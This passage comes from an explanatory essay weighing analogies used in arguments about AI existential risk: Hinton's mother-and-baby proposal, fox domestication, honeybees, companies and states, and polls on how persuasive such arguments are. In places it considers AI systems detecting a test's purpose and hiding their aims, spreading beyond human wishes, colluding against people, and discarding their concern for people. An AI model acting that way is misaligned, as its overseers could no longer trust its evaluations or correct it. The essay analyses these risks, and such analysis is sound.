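How the researcher adds it also matters. In a simplified version of the example, the network earns 3 points for helping and *r* points for ignoring the request, but multiplies *r* by 0.2 because someone goes thirsty. It will ignore the person when *r* is above 15, because 0.2 × *r* is then greater than 3. Balogh instead uses a veto, which rules out the harmful action whenever an acceptable one is available, however large the reward. Networks with this veto caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes.

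These were tiny worlds in which Balogh had defined harm in advance. Balogh also has no general result showing that a network would choose to keep the veto, and this is where Hinton relies most on what mothers are like. Hinton is modest about the proposal, and BetaKit's *AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton says we must convince AI* quotes him calling it "the best I can do here, so far".

Even an AI that cared about people might be bad for them. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the writer Brian Christian's worry that powerful AI could spoil people and leave them passive. Good parents help their children become independent, but in Hinton's comparison people are the babies, and they would never catch up with their mother.

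### Domesticated animals, companies and states

Dogs descend from wolves, and most live safely with families because people spent thousands of years breeding the friendlier animals. In an experiment that began in the Soviet Union in 1959, geneticists bred only the tamest foxes, and within several generations some cubs were seeking out human company.

Selecting foxes for tameness works because they don't know what the test is for. AI systems can sometimes detect a test's purpose, so developers who keep the best-behaved ones might end up with one that hides its aims. For the comparison to hold, selection would have to act on how a system is really disposed to behave. Unlike dog breeders, developers would also have to remain able to reject a system after it became more capable than they are.

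Humans must also keep control of the selection. *The selfish machine* treats natural selection as a matter of degree, with computer viruses as a marginal case because the most infectious ones survive, but people often wrote them and many never mutate. If AI systems began to multiply because they spread well, whether or not anyone wanted them, their development would resemble an infestation more than dog breeding.

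The comparison with honeybees gives another reason for optimism. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* compares people to bees, which humans have an incentive to look after because they pollinate crops. A misaligned system might likewise find people worth keeping, but only if they provide something it can't easily replace. The same condition limits the argument from comparative advantage.

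Companies and states are more capable than any single person, and their goals can differ from those of the people in them. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* includes the argument that highly competent agents with bad goals will end up controlling the future. It lists companies as an objection, because the same reasoning seems to apply to them, and anyone who makes the argument has to explain why companies aren't an existential risk.

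One explanation is that companies are made up of people and depend on them. Employees can resign or leak documents, customers can go elsewhere, and governments can break a company up. States are harder to restrain, and some have killed millions of their own citizens, but even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who follow orders. These comparisons are reassuring only if AI systems continue to need human cooperation.

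States also limit one another. Robin Hanson expects AI systems to have rivalries, just as clever people have never united against everyone else. For this to protect people, the rivalries would have to keep AI systems from joining forces at our expense.

### Do these arguments change anyone's mind?

If analogies mislead people as easily as Barnett fears, arguments that use them should be persuasive. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. They then read one argument, rated it from 1 to 5 and gave a new estimate. The polls used ten arguments for the danger, including the second species argument, and a control statement that AI might contribute a lot to music.

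In the main poll, 65 per cent of people didn't change their estimate, 20 per cent (about 100 people) raised it and 15 per cent (about 75) lowered it. If people who changed their minds were equally likely to go either way, a gap this large would still appear in roughly one poll in 15.

The arguments that raised estimates most were about human activity getting out of control, for example through catastrophic tools or very rapid change. The second species argument was in the next group. This ranking deserves little weight, because only about 45 people on average read each argument. The control argument did badly at raising estimates but got the third-highest rating. A reader of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that people may have thought it was a good argument about music.

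Counterarguments seemed to have a larger effect. In an early poll, AI Impacts printed some beneath each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. AI Impacts calls the whole exercise small and scrappy. The exercise also can't show whether the comparison with apes makes the argument more persuasive. Testing that would require giving one group the second species argument and another group the same premises without any animals.

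Experts may respond differently, but the evidence is indirect. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The arguments may have persuaded the others, or people who were already worried may have sought out the arguments.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) study the reasoning people give in public. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the premises behind them, from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. Of these conclusions, 209 were about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones to find the premises on which the speakers disagreed.

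On existential risk, about 40 per cent of the basic disagreements were about causes and 26 per cent were about forecasts. Only 19 per cent were about present facts, although facts made up 39 per cent of the premises. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun expects personal AI assistants to block manipulative AI much as spam filters block junk mail, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. They disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure, not about spam or physics.

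The podcast's guests aren't a representative sample of experts, and Koçak and colleagues don't measure whether anyone found the reasoning convincing. But if the results hold more widely, knowing more about gorillas would settle few of these disputes.

### Reasons to keep using analogies

One of Barnett's readers said that asking people to give up analogies was almost like asking them to stop thinking. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so every forecast about one relies on something people have seen. Tests on current AI systems also rely on a comparison, but these systems are much more like a superintelligence than apes, ants or alien civilisations are. That is an advantage, but another reader warned that it can make people overconfident, because they may forget to ask where the resemblance ends.

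Barnett is right that a direct argument is possible, and Carlsmith's six premises are one example. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) build another from instrumental goals, Good's intelligence explosion and the difficulty of specifying what people want. They illustrate that difficulty with King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat, but the argument doesn't depend on the story. Judging how likely each premise is still requires evidence from cases that already exist.

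Analogies can help show which evidence to look for. *Analogy bank for AI safety* gives the example of someone who argues that governments should regulate AI because, like cigarettes, it might do more harm than good. The conclusion follows only if AI and cigarettes are similar enough in the ways that matter for regulation, so that is the claim to investigate. The gorilla comparison raises the question of whether training can settle what a system wants, and the mother and baby comparison raises the question of whether a system would keep its concern for people if it could remove that concern. Researchers can begin to study both questions without knowing more about gorillas or mothers.

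Exchanging analogies can also reveal which fact two people disagree about. Some sceptics say that worrying about superintelligence is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes the reply that it is more like planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there. Which analogy fits better depends largely on whether anyone is seriously trying to build superintelligence, and Rogelberg reports that technology leaders such as Meta's Mark Zuckerberg are spending billions of dollars to do so.
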